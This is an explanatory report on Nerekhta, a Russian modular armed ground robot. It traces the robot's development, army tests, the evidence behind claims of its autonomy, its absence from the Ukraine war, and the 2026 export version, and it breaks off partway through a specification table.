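# Nerekhta: Russia's modular armed ground robot and the claims made for its autonomy

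## What Nerekhta is and where it came from, to 2017

Nerekhta is a small, tracked military unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). UGVs have no crew aboard and are steered by a remote operator or their own software. Depending on how it is equipped, Nerekhta carries a machine gun, instruments for directing artillery, or cargo and wounded soldiers. The V. A. Degtyarev Plant, an arms factory in Kovrov, east of Moscow, developed it with the Advanced Research Foundation (FPI, from its Russian initials), a state body that funds high-risk military research. Russia first showed the vehicle in October 2015.

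Nearly everything known about the machine comes from the plant, the foundation or the defence ministry, all of which have an interest in it. News agencies such as TASS and Interfax relay their statements and foreign trade sites reprint them, so a figure that appears in several places may have a single source.

### The plant and the foundation

Kovrov is a gunmaking town, and its Degtyarev plant has published a weekly newspaper, Дегтярёвец, since 1929. Дегтярёвец (2015) includes the memories of veterans who worked at the plant during the Second World War, when it was named after K. O. Kirkizh and made machine guns and ShVAK aircraft cannon. Some of them were colleagues of Vasily Degtyarev, the weapons designer the plant is now named after. After the war the plant also made motorcycles. By 2015 it was an open joint-stock company, and that April its shareholders re-elected A. V. Tmenov as general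 director.

The foundation supplied a different kind of help. Melanie Rovery, in *Russia's FPI unveils Marker armed UGV*, describes it as Russia's equivalent of DARPA, the American agency that funds speculative defence technology. The foundation says in its presentation, *О Фонде перспективных исследований* (About the Advanced Research Foundation), that all its projects begin in the interests of defence and security. It says it takes a technology to readiness level 5 or 6 which, on the usual nine-step scale, means a prototype that works in realistic conditions but is not yet a product. It counts 878 pieces of intellectual property from its projects between 2013 and 2023, of which 253 went to federal bodies and state corporations.

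The foundation's job ends with a demonstrator. Before the armed forces can adopt a weapon, it must pass the ministry's formal trials, known as state tests, and a successful demonstration for the foundation does not count as a state test.

Within the foundation, the National Centre for the Development of Technologies and Basic Elements of Robotics was responsible for the work on Nerekhta. Its experts took part in the design, according to *New UGV planned for Russian Army* (Gerden, 2017). Oleg Martyanov headed the centre when he spoke to Interfax for *Combat robot Nerekhta confirms characteristics in military tests* (2019). An early TASS report, carried by the trade site Army Recognition, names a third developer, the High Precision Systems association, but Interfax mentions only the plant and the foundation.

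None of these accounts gives a start date for the project. The foundation's tally of results begins in 2013 and a working vehicle existed by autumn 2015, so the joint work had lasted two or three years at most by then. The plant may have had its own chassis before the joint work began.

Army Recognition's *Russian robotic system Nerektha will be ready soon for trials* (2015) places Nerekhta's first showing at the defence ministry's Innovations Day in early October 2015. Sputnik (2016), the Russian state news outlet, also dates it to that autumn. Army Guide's *Nerehta*, an entry in an online equipment catalogue, gives 2016, which must be a mistake because TASS was already describing the exhibit in 2015.

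An unnamed defence industry source told TASS at the time that the example on display was "virtually ready for trials", but that the harder task was finding an agency with a use for it.

### Remote control and autonomy

Using an armed robot to attack a farmhouse where enemy soldiers may be hiding involves five jobs. Someone has to drive the robot there without tipping it into a ditch, search the camera picture and notice a figure at a window, and work out whether that figure is an enemy soldier, a farmer or one of their own side. They then have to aim the gun, allowing for distance and movement, and fire it. Under remote control, a person at a console does all five jobs over a radio or cable link. Autonomy means that the machine does a job without a person, and a designer can automate any one of the five while leaving the others to a person.

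The jobs differ in difficulty and in how much harm a mistake can do. Keeping a gun pointed at a target the operator has already marked is fairly modest automation. Telling a soldier from a farmer in bad light is much harder, and a mistake can kill the wrong person. "Autonomous" could describe a robot that drives itself but waits for a human to shoot, or one that a human drives but that picks its own targets, so the word conveys little unless the speaker also names the function.

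The ordinary Russian word for autonomy, *avtonomnost*, also means endurance, or how long a vehicle can run before it needs fuel or a charge. In a specification, "ten hours of *avtonomnost*" refers to this running time and not to what the software can do.

Russian military writers have tended to expect autonomy to develop function by function. Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, a study for an Estonian defence institute, report that movement, awareness of surroundings and engagement are expected to reach different levels because each poses its own problems. Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, a survey for the US Army, cites two cruder, formal classifications. A 2016 Russian newspaper article sorts robots into controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous generations, and a 2019 article in the journal *Military Thought* sorts them into programmed, adaptive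 and intelligent ones. Both schemes give the whole machine one rank, so neither can show that a robot drives itself but cannot shoot by itself.

Thomas records that in a radio interview in October 2015, days after the Innovations Day, the foundation's deputy head, Igor Denisov, used "robot" for both remote-controlled platforms and systems that make decisions automatically. By that usage, Nerekhta could be called a robot even if it had no autonomy.

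Army Guide describes the first version as remotely controlled. In 2016 Denisov spoke to TASS about a successor, Nerekhta-2. Army Recognition's *Russia defense industry works on the design of the next generation* (2016) reports his account that it "will move automatically in rough terrain" and that projects for a self-sustained movement and fire control system were under discussion. Since he presented automatic driving as an improvement in the next model, the existing one probably had little or none. He also promised "additional automation elements" for the existing vehicle by the end of the year, but did not list them.

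A practical reason to want more autonomy was that a remotely controlled robot depends on its link to the operator. Allik and colleagues note that buildings block signals and that an enemy can intercept them. A cable avoids both problems but can snag, and a drone overhead can relay the signal only as long as it survives. A robot that could operate on its own would not need the link, although in 2021 the same analysts thought Russian AI was unlikely to make that possible in the near future.

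According to a 2019 Russian article that Thomas summarises, the armed forces at that time trusted the decision to open fire only to a human working by remote control. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports a prevalent view among Russian specialists that an operator must stay in the decision cycle, alongside predictions that total autonomy is inevitable. Allik and colleagues question what any such assurance means, since a human hand on the "trigger" might be a person who approves each burst or one who authorises a mission once and lets the machine finish it.

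### The first version, part by part

Nerekhta is a small vehicle, with a chassis 2.5 metres long, 1.6 metres wide and about 90 centimetres tall, according to a 2017 Sputnik article, *WATCH as Russian Robot Tankette Squares Off Against 'Robot Kamikaze'*. The article puts its weight at about a ton, but an anonymous ARMSNET database entry, *Nerehta Russian Armed Unmanned Ground Vehicle (AUGV)*, lists 1,700 kg. The difference matches the 700 kg payload that Army Guide reports, so one figure may be for the empty vehicle and the other for a full load, but this is a guess, and ARMSNET is a weak source.

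Electric motors drive the tracks. They are quiet, which suits a scout, but batteries limit the vehicle's range. Denisov said in 2016 that the foundation was developing hybrid engines so that robots could make long marches at high speed, which suggests that limited range was a problem.

Army Guide gives the control range as up to 20 km from a vehicle, and considerably more with a mast or from high ground. *In Russia will be tested the Nerehta combat robot* (Way, 2017), on the same site, has almost the same wording and credits it to "open sources". The two pages therefore count as one claim, with no test to support it. The figure is also generous. A common rule puts the radio horizon in kilometres at 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. If the robot's antenna is 2 metres above flat ground, the operator's must be about 12 metres up to give a clear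 path at 20 km. Signals at some military frequencies bend a little past the horizon, but woods, hills and houses shorten the range.

On this platform the plant offered three interchangeable units, or modules: combat, artillery reconnaissance and transport.

The plant told Interfax that the combat module carries either a 12.7 mm Kord heavy machine gun or a 7.62 mm Kalashnikov tank machine gun, with an AG-30M automatic grenade launcher as an option. The developers were also considering anti-tank missiles. A blog post from the end of 2017, *Russia to Adopt the “NEREKHTA” Unmanned Ground Vehicle*, includes a photograph of a turret with the Kord and the grenade launcher side by side, so the launcher could supplement the machine gun as well as replace it. Mönch's trade article *Applications and Developments Proliferate in Tandem* gives the launcher's calibre as 40 mm and lists anti-tank missiles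 as already fitted. Both details conflict with the plant's account, in which the launcher is the AG-30M, a 30 mm weapon, and the missiles were only under consideration.

According to the 2015 TASS report, the 7.62 mm version carries up to 500 rounds. A gun of that type fires roughly 700 to 800 rounds a minute, so the supply would last about 40 seconds of continuous fire. Someone would then have to bring the robot back or walk out to it to reload.

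The artillery reconnaissance module does the work of a forward observer, the soldier who watches the enemy and tells distant gunners where to shoot. To locate a target, an observer needs their own position, the bearing to the target and the distance to it. If the observer stands at map coordinates (E, N) and the target lies at distance R on a bearing β, measured clockwise from north, the target's coordinates are (E + R sin β, N + R cos β). At 4 km, a one-degree error in the bearing shifts the calculated position by about 70 metres. Once the guns fire, the observer sees where the shells land and sends corrections. Observers must stay within sight of the enemy to do this, so the job is dangerous and an obvious one to give to a machine.

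According to Army Guide, the module also locates enemy artillery positions. Artillery usually sits well behind the front, out of sight from the ground, so finding it takes radar, sound sensors or a view from the air. The catalogue doesn't mention radar or sound sensors, but it does mention an unmanned helicopter that works with the vehicle. This may be the "aerial component" that Denisov promised in 2016.

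The transport module carries ammunition forward and brings the wounded back. In January 2016, Sputnik emphasized these jobs over the gun and called Nerekhta "essentially a reconnaissance vehicle".

Modularity is meant to save money and effort. An army that buys one chassis needs only one set of spare parts, one type of console and one course for operators, and it can convert a cargo carrier to replace a lost gun carrier. The platform also appealed to the foundation because, according to Denisov, it was the easiest to modify. He called it "a laboratory" for testing new solutions. But every module has to fit within the same 700 kg and use the same batteries, and a robot fitted with a gun is not available to carry stretchers.

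### The plans that made room for it

Official interest in military robots was high. Allik and colleagues report that the defence minister personally led a commission on developing them, and that no public information exists on the scale of the research. In 2014 the ministry's robotics research centre published a volume of principles and classifications for military robots.

Writers on these plans often state that robots were to make up 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. Thomas repeats the figure, citing an article by S. Popov in the August 2017 issue of *Armeyskiy Sbornik*, a journal for the ground forces. Allik and colleagues quote a similar figure from another Russian author, Sergei Makarenko, who wrote in 2016 that the American armed forces expected robots to form 30 percent of their combat vehicles by 2030. Perhaps a Russian belief about US plans turned into a Russian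 goal, but the similarity alone cannot establish that. No decree, programme text or ministerial statement setting the Russian figure has surfaced, so it is safer to treat it as an expectation in a military journal than as state policy.

In September 2015, a few weeks before Nerekhta's debut, Leonid Orlenko argued in a Russian defence weekly that a robotic infantry company could deliver seven times the firepower with 20 percent fewer personnel and operate three times faster. Allik and colleagues, who cite him, warn against taking these figures as absolute but think they show what attracted the planners. They probably draw too sharp a contrast when they say that Western armies want robots mainly to spare soldiers' lives, while Russia wants them for greater effect in battle. A 2017 article by A. Kalistratov, which Thomas also summarises, defines a military robot as a device that replaces a human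 "to preserve life" or to work where humans cannot. Kalistratov also described robotic battalions and regiments that would cover gaps in a defence, block assaults and serve as a reserve.

Other robots competed with Nerekhta for any place in such units. Thomas cites analysts who wrote in 2019 that Russia's chief priority in ground robotics was more onboard firepower, and who listed Nerekhta, Vikhr, Uran-9, Soratnik and Platforma-M as examples. Vikhr, a converted infantry fighting vehicle, weighs 14.7 tonnes according to Allik and colleagues' tables. The same tables include the Volk-2, which weighs 980 kg and has a choice of machine guns and grenade launcher similar to Nerekhta's. Interfax's list of Russian combat robots in 2019 also includes Kungas and Argo.

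Gerden reported that by May 2017 the defence ministry had opened talks with the plant about a planned supply of the vehicle. That autumn the ministry declared itself ready to accept it, IBTimes UK reported in *Russian forces to field robot tank Nerekhta after it aced manned*.

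## Army tests and claims of autonomy, 2017–2021

### Alabino and the winter tests

The ministry's announcement followed tests at Alabino, a proving ground outside Moscow. In late October 2017 Colonel Oleg Pomazuev, who ran the innovation department in the ministry's research directorate, told the Russian news site Military Review that Nerekhta had "outperformed" manned vehicles there. He did not say which vehicles or by what measures. Defense One's *Russia Says It Will Field a Robot Tank that Outperforms Humans* lists the BRDM scout car and the GAZ Tigr, an armoured 4×4, as Russian vehicles of similar size and armament, though both weigh several times as much as Nerekhta.

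The claim is hard to assess without knowing which measures were used. A robot 90 cm tall is harder to see and hit than an armoured car, but the armoured car is faster, travels further and carries a crew who can look around. Nerekhta could have outperformed the armoured car on several measures and still been less useful.

The date of the tests is uncertain. IBTimes UK dates them to late October, which is when Pomazuev spoke. The blog post *Russia to Adopt the “NEREKHTA” Unmanned Ground Vehicle* puts them in the summer and adds that the robot fired accurately and crossed obstacles well. None of these accounts includes a hit rate, a firing distance or a description of how the operators controlled the vehicle.

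Pomazuev's plans were more modest than his claim. According to IBTimes UK, he said the army would use the robot "in the current version", so it wasn't waiting for the automatic driving promised for Nerekhta-2. He said the robot's current jobs were reconnaissance, demining and firefighting, and that assault was something to consider later. The ministry intended to test two competitors, Soratnik and Uran-9, before its final decision. Gerden had reported talks about a purchase in May, so Pomazuev was probably praising a machine that his ministry already wanted to buy.

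In December 2017, about two months after Pomazuev said the army would take Nerekhta, the army tested it in winter conditions at the 467th training centre of the Western Military District. Interfax quoted the ministry as saying the aim was to determine "the place of the combat robot in the structure of the units".

That same month, the ministry's television channel released film of drills in the Vladimir region, where the plant is located, which probably shows the same tests. According to Sputnik, the film shows two Nerekhtas advancing alongside infantry and armoured vehicles. One blasts a hole in a brick wall with its heavy machine gun. The other fires a machine gun and a grenade launcher at "robot kamikazes", small remote-controlled vehicles that can carry up to 250 kg of explosives. A moving vehicle is harder to hit than a wall because the gunner has to aim ahead of it. But the ministry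 chose which shots to show, so the film is evidence that the weapons worked but gives little indication of how often they hit.

### Kungas and the road to state tests

Also in December 2017, the ministry showed the command of the Ground Forces a wider project called Kungas, according to Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018). Kungas is a family of five robots, and Nerekhta is the second largest. Overt Defense's *Russia Testing Kungas UGV Family* describes the others as a 12 kg wheeled robot that a soldier can carry, a 200 kg wheeled robot, a two-tonne air-transportable tracked vehicle for fire support, and an uncrewed version of the BTR-MDM armoured personnel carrier.

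Overt Defense gives Nerekhta's weight as 2,500 kg and its payload as 500 kg, but no earlier source had put the weight above 1,700 kg. The Kungas version may be a heavier redesign, in which case the results from Alabino might not apply to it. Alternatively, someone may have measured the same vehicle differently.

Dmitry Fufaev, the plant's deputy chief designer, said that engineers had hurriedly reworked the robot's communications and control systems to meet the requirements of Kungas. In *Nerekhta multifunctional UGV on the State tests*, Way (2019) quotes him as saying that the plant entered preliminary tests with three prototypes "3 months after the final approval of the technical specifications in February 2018". This could mean that the tests began in either February or May. The plant also supplied a weapon station for a larger robot intended for the Airborne Forces, and a truck to transport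 the equipment.

Fufaev's timetable is hard to reconcile with a statement by the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. On 15 March 2018 Shoigu told a forum that state and army tests of combat robots were "nearing completion" and that he hoped serial production would begin that year. Nerekhta's Kungas prototypes had at most just entered preliminary tests, which come before state tests. Shoigu didn't name a robot, and he may have meant Uran-9, since Russian television had reported a year earlier that its tests were almost finished.

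By February 2019 Fufaev was speaking of state commission tests that would end in a document recommending that the armed forces adopt the whole complex, as though the favourable result were already settled. The commission's findings have not become public, although an October 2026 headline in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta mentioned robots that had passed state tests.

Oleg Martyanov, of the foundation's robotics centre, gave Interfax the next progress report in May 2019. He said Nerekhta was undergoing tests at the ministry and "confirms all its stated characteristics", but he did not list the characteristics or give any measurements. His centre had helped to develop the robot, and without a published specification nobody outside the programme could check his claim. His statement does show that testing was still under way nineteen months after Pomazuev's announcement.

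In November 2019 the ministry displayed the Kungas robots during blast tests at its 12th Central Research Institute. Overt Defense does not give the size of the charges, their distance from the vehicles or the vehicles' condition afterwards.

Overt Defense also reports that a single controller can command all the Kungas variants. This could mean that one type of console works with any of the five, which would simplify training and supply but require no autonomy. It could also mean that one person can run all five at once, in which case the robots must do some of the driving themselves. Thomas describes a Russian system of the second kind, Unikum, which existed at least as a project. It could control ten robots, divide roles among them, send them to good positions and search for targets, while leaving attacks to an operator. Thomas doesn't connect it with Nerekhta.

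### Zapad-2021

Zapad-2021 was a large exercise that Russia held with Belarus in September 2021. On 13 September the ministry announced that Uran-9 and Nerekhta had operated within regular formations for the first time, at the Mulino proving ground in the Nizhny Novgorod region. According to TASS's report of the announcement, the Nerekhtas carried out reconnaissance and provided fire support. The ministry did not disclose how many took part, what they hit, how far away their operators were or whether any broke down.

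TASS adds that Nerekhta can correct artillery fire and deliver ammunition. According to the published summary of *Zapad military drills showcase Russian unmanned robots' battlefield breakthrough* (Wellman, 2021), the robot made deliveries during the exercise, but the ministry's statement supports only the claim that it could make them.

Wellman describes both machines as remote-controlled. TASS's *Attack robots were used during Zapad-2021 exercise first time* reports Shoigu's review of the exercise on 6 October. He calls the Platforma-M robots used near Kaliningrad "remote-controlled tracked robots", but doesn't say how Uran-9 and Nerekhta were controlled at Mulino. Still, he was keen to advertise new technology and would have had good reason to mention autonomy if the robots had shown any.

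Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at CNA, a US research organisation, calls the event a scripted drill in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* and notes that such exercises involved very few robots. He thinks Russia had too little time before 2022 to work out how these machines should fight alongside ordinary troops, the problem that the winter tests of 2017 were supposed to address.

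At about the same time, Nerekhtas guarded intercontinental missile silos in less publicised tests with the Strategic Missile Forces, according to Altair's *Rosja zamawia roboty Nierechta* (2021), an article in the Polish trade press. Altair cites a report in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that the ministry had decided to order more of the robots, mainly to protect strategic sites, but there was no information on numbers or delivery dates. Guard duty suits a remotely controlled vehicle fairly well because the ground is familiar, the operator can sit nearby, and the army can put up antennas in advance.

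### The claims of autonomy

Only a few of the statements that credit Nerekhta with doing something by itself have a named speaker. Igor Denisov, the foundation's deputy head, made all of these in August 2016.

| Date | Speaker and source | What the machine would do | Which machine, and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Denisov, in Army Recognition | Drive automatically over rough terrain | Nerekhta-2, promised |
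| August 2016 | Denisov, in Army Recognition | Control its own movement and fire | Future ground robots, under discussion |
| August 2016 | Denisov, in Army Recognition | Operate in a "self-contained grouping" of ground robots | Nerekhta-2 project, expected |
| August 2016 | Denisov, in Army Recognition | Work with an "aerial component" | Nerekhta, promised for late 2016 |
| December 2017 | Nobody named, in Sputnik | Run "fully automated"; travel "independently" for up to 40 km | Existing Nerekhta, asserted |
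| Late 2019 | Nobody named, in Overt Defense | Operate in autonomous armed teams, perhaps with drone swarms | Russian UGVs generally, aim for testing by 2025 |
| Undated | Nobody named, in Army Guide | Work with an unmanned helicopter | Existing Nerekhta, asserted |

It is unclear which vehicle was to receive the "additional automation elements" that Denisov promised. TASS links them to Nerekhta, while Sputnik's *Russia's Nerekhta-2 Combat Robot to Be Presented in 2016* (2016) applies the same remarks to Nerekhta-2. In both versions, he expected a demonstration at a proving ground late that year. None of the accounts of the 2017 tests mentions the army trying out Nerekhta-2 or automatic driving.

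He told Sputnik that a soldier needs "a personal assistant, a weapon carrier", and that the foundation was treating the robot's control system as part of a future infantryman's equipment. A machine that follows a soldier and carries a weapon would need some ability to drive itself, but it would not need to choose targets.

Sputnik's phrase about travelling "independently" for 40 km is probably a mistranslation of *avtonomnost*, which can also mean endurance. At the stated top speed of 30 km/h, the robot would cover 40 km in 80 minutes, a plausible running time for a small battery vehicle. "Fully automated" is harder to explain as a mistranslation. Sputnik gives no source for the phrase, which may just be a journalist's term for a vehicle with no crew.

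A much stronger claim appears in anonymous weapons databases. One entry, *Nerekhta UGV*, says Russia has "explicitly stated its intention" to develop versions that engage targets without human authorisation. It also says Nerekhta autonomously escorted convoys and engaged targets in exercises between 2017 and 2020. The entry cites no speaker, date or document for either claim, and no named Russian official is known to have stated such an intention.

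Denisov's remark about movement and fire control comes closest to a claim that a machine would decide whom to shoot, but he said much less than that. In ordinary military usage, "fire control" means getting a shot onto a target, which includes measuring the distance, correcting for movement and steadying the gun. A system could do all of that and still wait for a person to give permission to fire.

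The database entry may also confuse Nerekhta with other robots. It lists Nerekhta's grenade launcher as the AG-17A, while the plant lists the AG-30M. Interfax's 2018 article mentions the AG-17A among the weapons of another robot, Soratnik. A similar mix-up could account for the claim about autonomy. Army Recognition's *Russian Udar UCGV Unmanned Combat Ground Vehicle will be a fully autonomous* quotes an unnamed industry source who promised that Udar, a larger vehicle from a different institute in Kovrov, would be able to fight "in the automatic mode". This is only a guess, but it would explain why the database's claim has no source of its own.

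Official Russian statements mostly favored human control over strikes. In Breaking Defense's April 2021 article *Inside Russia's Robot Army*, Bendett says that the ministry, like many Russian specialists, wanted a human to make the final decision to strike, even though it expected full autonomy eventually. His account offers some evidence of a general Russian interest in weapons that fire by themselves, but not of a stated plan to build a Nerekhta that does.

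### Who did what in an engagement

If a Nerekhta had attacked the farmhouse with the figure at the window before 2022, a person would have driven it there. Altair states that the robot could neither move nor fire by itself and needed constant remote control. The automatic driving Denisov described belonged to a successor. The main evidence for autonomy is Sputnik's use of the word "independently", which is ambiguous.

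A person would also have searched the camera picture and noticed the figure. The evidence for this is thinner, because the sources describe the purpose of the robot's sensors but almost nothing about the software behind them. No named official claimed that Nerekhta could detect people or vehicles automatically. It might have had a simple aid that no one mentioned, such as a box drawn around anything that moved.

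The operator also had to work out whether the figure was a soldier or a farmer. None of the traceable claims about Nerekhta concerns this distinction.

Aiming is the step most likely to have been partly automated. The operator moved the motorized gun by remote control. Many remotely controlled weapon stations also steady the gun and can keep it on a target the operator has marked. The film of Nerekhta hitting moving vehicles is consistent with such a feature, but equally consistent with a skilled operator firing at a slow target.

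The evidence on firing is better. In their 2019 Russian article on choosing weapons for robots of this class, P. A. Dul'nev and V. V. Korablin reserved the decision to open fire for a human operator. According to Thomas, they include Nerekhta among their examples.

Bendett's later review of the whole group supports this. He lists thirteen types of ground robot that the ministry fielded or tested before February 2022, including Nerekhta, and finds that an operator "in relative proximity" controlled every one. Most existed in very small numbers, many as single prototypes, and the army tested them mainly where they were not under attack. He had told Breaking Defense in 2021 that Russia's autonomous ground robots and drones all worked under "constant human supervision". That is a slightly weaker claim, because a person can supervise a vehicle that drives itself, as one machine on his list did.

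### Uran-9 in Syria and Marker in the snow

Uran-9, a much bigger robot than Nerekhta, weighs 12 tonnes and carries a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled flamethrowers. Its record is the best check on claims about Russian ground robots, because the army took it to Syria and a critical Russian account of its performance there became public in June 2018.

The account came from the defence ministry's own 3rd Central Research Institute. The designers had planned for control of Uran-9 over several kilometres, but among low buildings the operators managed only 300 to 500 metres. They lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The running gear was unreliable, the cannon sometimes fired late or failed, and the vehicle couldn't shoot accurately on the move. Its sights could pick out targets only to about 2 km. An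 unnamed industry source replied later that year that the vehicle had performed well, but added that engineers were working on its range, response time and data link, much the same problems the institute had reported.

Bendett told Breaking Defense that all the public data on Uran-9's tests showed a human operator directing the vehicle, although the magazine notes that descriptions routinely credit the robot with finding its own way to a human-chosen target and then destroying it. The long losses of contact in Syria also suggest that Uran-9 relied on an operator, since a robot that could drive itself might have reversed out of trouble or returned to where it last had a signal.

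The ministry announced that Uran-9s had hit targets 3 to 5 km away in the 2021 exercise, much farther than the sights had worked in Syria. Engineers may have improved the sights by then, or the crews may have known in advance where the targets stood, which is quite possible in a scripted drill. Douro's *Extensive Trials During ZAPAD-21* cites an interview with the Ground Forces commander, Oleg Salyukov, for a control distance of 1.5 km, with four robots sharing a truck-mounted command unit. By comparison, Army Guide's figure of 20 km for the much smaller Nerekhta looks like a best case over open ground, if anyone achieved it at all.

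Marker is the machine on Bendett's list that drove itself. The foundation developed it as a testbed with the company Android Technology, and Rovery reports that the early, tracked version could take its target from the sight on a soldier's rifle. The soldier still chose the target, and the robot turned its weapon toward it.

The foundation's most impressive claim is that a wheeled Marker crossed 30 km of snowy forest-steppe in the Chelyabinsk region in an hour and a half, an average of 20 km/h. The system received the coordinates of its destination and planned its own route, using cameras and neural networks to steer around trees, bushes and ravines. Defence Blog's *Russia unveils new modular unmanned ground vehicle* takes all this from the foundation's press release. The quoted passages don't mention how many attempts the run took, whether a person intervened or whether anyone outside the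 foundation watched.

Even so, the claim is far more specific than anything the foundation or the plant had said about Nerekhta, since it gives a function, a distance, a time and a type of terrain. In 2016 Denisov had called Nerekhta the "laboratory" for new ideas in ground robots, but the claim suggests that by the end of the decade the foundation was using Marker for its work on autonomy instead.

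Marker's developer, Dudorov, said in 2023 that the robot could detect an object, turn towards it and track it faster than a person could, which he thought would be useful against drones. It still needed an operator's permission to fire, Sputnik (2023) reports. None of these accounts mentions anyone fitting Marker's driving or tracking system to Nerekhta.

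## The war in Ukraine and the export version, 2022–2026

### Absent from the fighting

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, five months after Nerekhta appeared at Zapad-2021. Bendett's 2024 review of Russia's ground robots found that the army had not deployed or tested Nerekhta, Uran-9, Soratnik, Udar or the Kungas vehicles in the fighting up to May of that year. Nerekhta would seem well suited to the war, since it can scout, shoot and carry stretchers.

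A few other pre-war robots did reach Ukraine. The army used Uran-6, a demining vehicle, but only in areas already cleared of threats. A Platforma-M appeared in occupied territory in May 2023, probably for a trial away from direct combat. Early that year, state media announced that a volunteer group with military ties would test Marker in the Donbas, but no results followed.

Two years without a public report of Nerekhta in Ukraine is fairly good evidence that the robot was not there. The pro-Russian Telegram channels Bendett follows publicise even homemade carts, and the ministry had been keen to show off Nerekhta before the war. However, Bendett worked from public sources, so he could have missed a secret trial.

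His main explanation is drones. Within 10 to 15 km of the line of contact, both sides watch the ground from the air almost continuously. They can strike a vehicle within minutes of spotting it, using artillery or first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target through an onboard camera. Nerekhta would need 20 to 30 minutes to cross that zone, even at the 30 km/h once claimed for it. Some Russian analysts foresaw part of this problem in 2021, when they warned that artillery would destroy robots such as Uran-9 in a battle between well-armed sides.

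Tank crews fit cages and screens to protect against drones, but Bendett thinks these could do more harm than good on a robot, whose operator already has to make sense of the battle from a monitor.

Russia kept sending tanks forward even though they are much easier to see than the robots, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. But it had many tanks and only a handful of robots, and it had not yet worked out how to use the robots alongside other troops. Bendett adds that the ministry called combat robots expendable but never published a clear plan for accepting their loss or recovering damaged ones.

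### The robots that took over

The robots that Russia did send were mostly small. Bendett describes the wheeled Yozhik-R, which carries 5 kg and does reconnaissance, and the tracked Lyagushka and Skorpion, which carry mines up to Ukrainian dugouts and blow themselves up. The SEM-350, which has a range of 2 to 5 km and a two-hour battery, carries supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. Volunteers and soldiers built many more robots, often just big enough for one casualty or about 90 kg of supplies.

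The best known is Kuryer (Courier), a light modular robot from a volunteer project led by the pro-war blogger Boris Rozhin. He put the price of the basic platform at about 1 million roubles, or $11,000. The ministry's Platforma-M reportedly cost 6 million roubles, or about $70,000, so an army could lose five Kuryers for less than the price of one Platforma-M. Rozhin was promoting his own machine, and his figure may leave out the weapons. Bendett gives no price for Nerekhta but says that the larger pre-war designs cost more than Platforma-M.

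Kuryer did not survive much better. A Russian soldier wrote in April 2024 that several of them had surprised Ukrainian defenders with machine-gun fire during an assault on trenches. In footage dated 29 March, which Bendett thinks may be of the same attack, Ukrainian FPV drones find and destroy the robots. Such losses are tolerable only if replacements are cheap and plentiful. In May 2024, an officer asked President Putin whether Russia could mass-produce robots like Kuryer, and Putin said it could.

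By 2026 the ministry was publicising Kuryer itself. Fiorenza (2026), in *Russia shows more applications of Kuryer UGV*, describes a ministry video from March of a Kuryer supplying troops in Ukraine. In April, bloggers showed others with an 82 mm automatic mortar and a North Korean 107 mm rocket launcher. Established companies had also entered the market. Rostec's *High-Precision Systems Supplied a Batch of the Depesha Crawler-Mounted System* (2025) announces a delivery to the ministry of tracked robots that carry 100 kg at up to 15 km/h. In June 2026 the maker of another small robot, Katyusha, told TASS that it was already supplying troops in Ukraine. Katyusha weighs 177 kg and can carry 200 kg of cargo for 20 km.

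*От «Депеши» до «Нерехты»* (From Depesha to Nerekhta, 2026), an article in the Russian motoring magazine Za Rulem, says ground robots made 60 to 95 percent of deliveries near the line of contact over the previous year, depending on the sector. Mingaliev's *Железные пехотинцы* (Iron Infantrymen, 2026), in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, puts their share of supply tasks at up to 90 percent in some sectors. Neither article explains who counted or how, and both figures may come from the same official source. The robots' share of cargo by weight could be lower, because a robot with 100 kg of water and a truck with several tonnes of shells each count as one delivery. The figures are plausible for the most dangerous stretches, where Bendett found supply runs under repeated drone attack in 2024.

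Like the old robots, the new ones mostly depend on an operator. Mingaliev says operators control them by radio, mobile phone network or optical fibre. He says today's machines can return to a set point or continue along a preset route if they lose the signal, whereas the Soviet "teletanks" of the 1930s stopped and waited. This is some autonomy in driving, but he is describing modern ground robots in general, and the claim may not apply to Nerekhta.

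### Nerekhta returns, July 2026

Nerekhta reappeared in the summer of 2026. On 24 July the newspaper Izvestia reported that the defence ministry had shown a new generation of combat robots. *Беспилотная серия* (Unmanned Series; Kretsul, 2026) presents Nerekhta and a robot called Karakal as *perspektivnye* ("promising" or "future") models for reconnaissance and assault. This is an odd term for a machine that the ministry had said it was ready to accept nearly nine years earlier. The robots may have been shown at an arms exhibition near Moscow. Zvezda, the ministry's television channel, reported that a deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, had visited the exhibition the day before.

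The news site Lenta.ru reported that Karakal carried Kornet anti-tank missiles. Nerekhta appeared in a new air-defence version. According to a later Lenta.ru article, this version has Kalashnikov machine guns and a radar for detecting small drones.

An anti-drone version is a sensible response to the threat that had probably helped keep Nerekhta out of the war. It also increases the need for automation. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so someone has that long to notice it, swing the gun round, aim ahead of it and hit it. A radar can take over part of the search. Lenta.ru's description does not cover how the gun is aimed or who decides to fire.

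The claims for a new version of Kuryer were more specific. In August 2026 Zvezda reported that the robot's updated sight, which combines a camera, a thermal imager and a rangefinder, could track air targets automatically and make the operator's work much easier. An observer could test the tracking claim. The mention of an operator suggests that a person still had a part in the engagement, though perhaps a small one.

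### Nerekhta-E

On 8 October 2026 the state arms exporter, Rosoboronexport, announced that it would market an export version, Nerekhta-E. According to Interfax, the company's head, Alexander Mikheev, said that supplying robots to "friendly" countries was part of its job, but that manufacturers' obligations to the Russian defence ministry came first. Two days later Sputnik Việt Nam's *Robot Nerekhta-E ra mắt trên trường quốc tế* (2026) reported the news in Vietnamese, with a headline about combat, reconnaissance and rescue.

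The table compares the Nerekhta-E with the first version. Most of the Nerekhta-E figures come from Rosoboronexport, via Interfax. The weapon details come from Boyko (2026), *Первые боевые роботы, прошедшие госиспытания, выходят на передовую* (First Combat Robots to Pass State Tests Head for the Front Line). The armour rating and electric range come from Za Rulem.

| | First version, 2015–2017 | Nerekhta-E, 2026 |
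|---|---|---|
| Mass | About 1 t according to Sputnik, 1.7 t according to ARMSNET | 2.1 t, or 2.7 t with the transport module |
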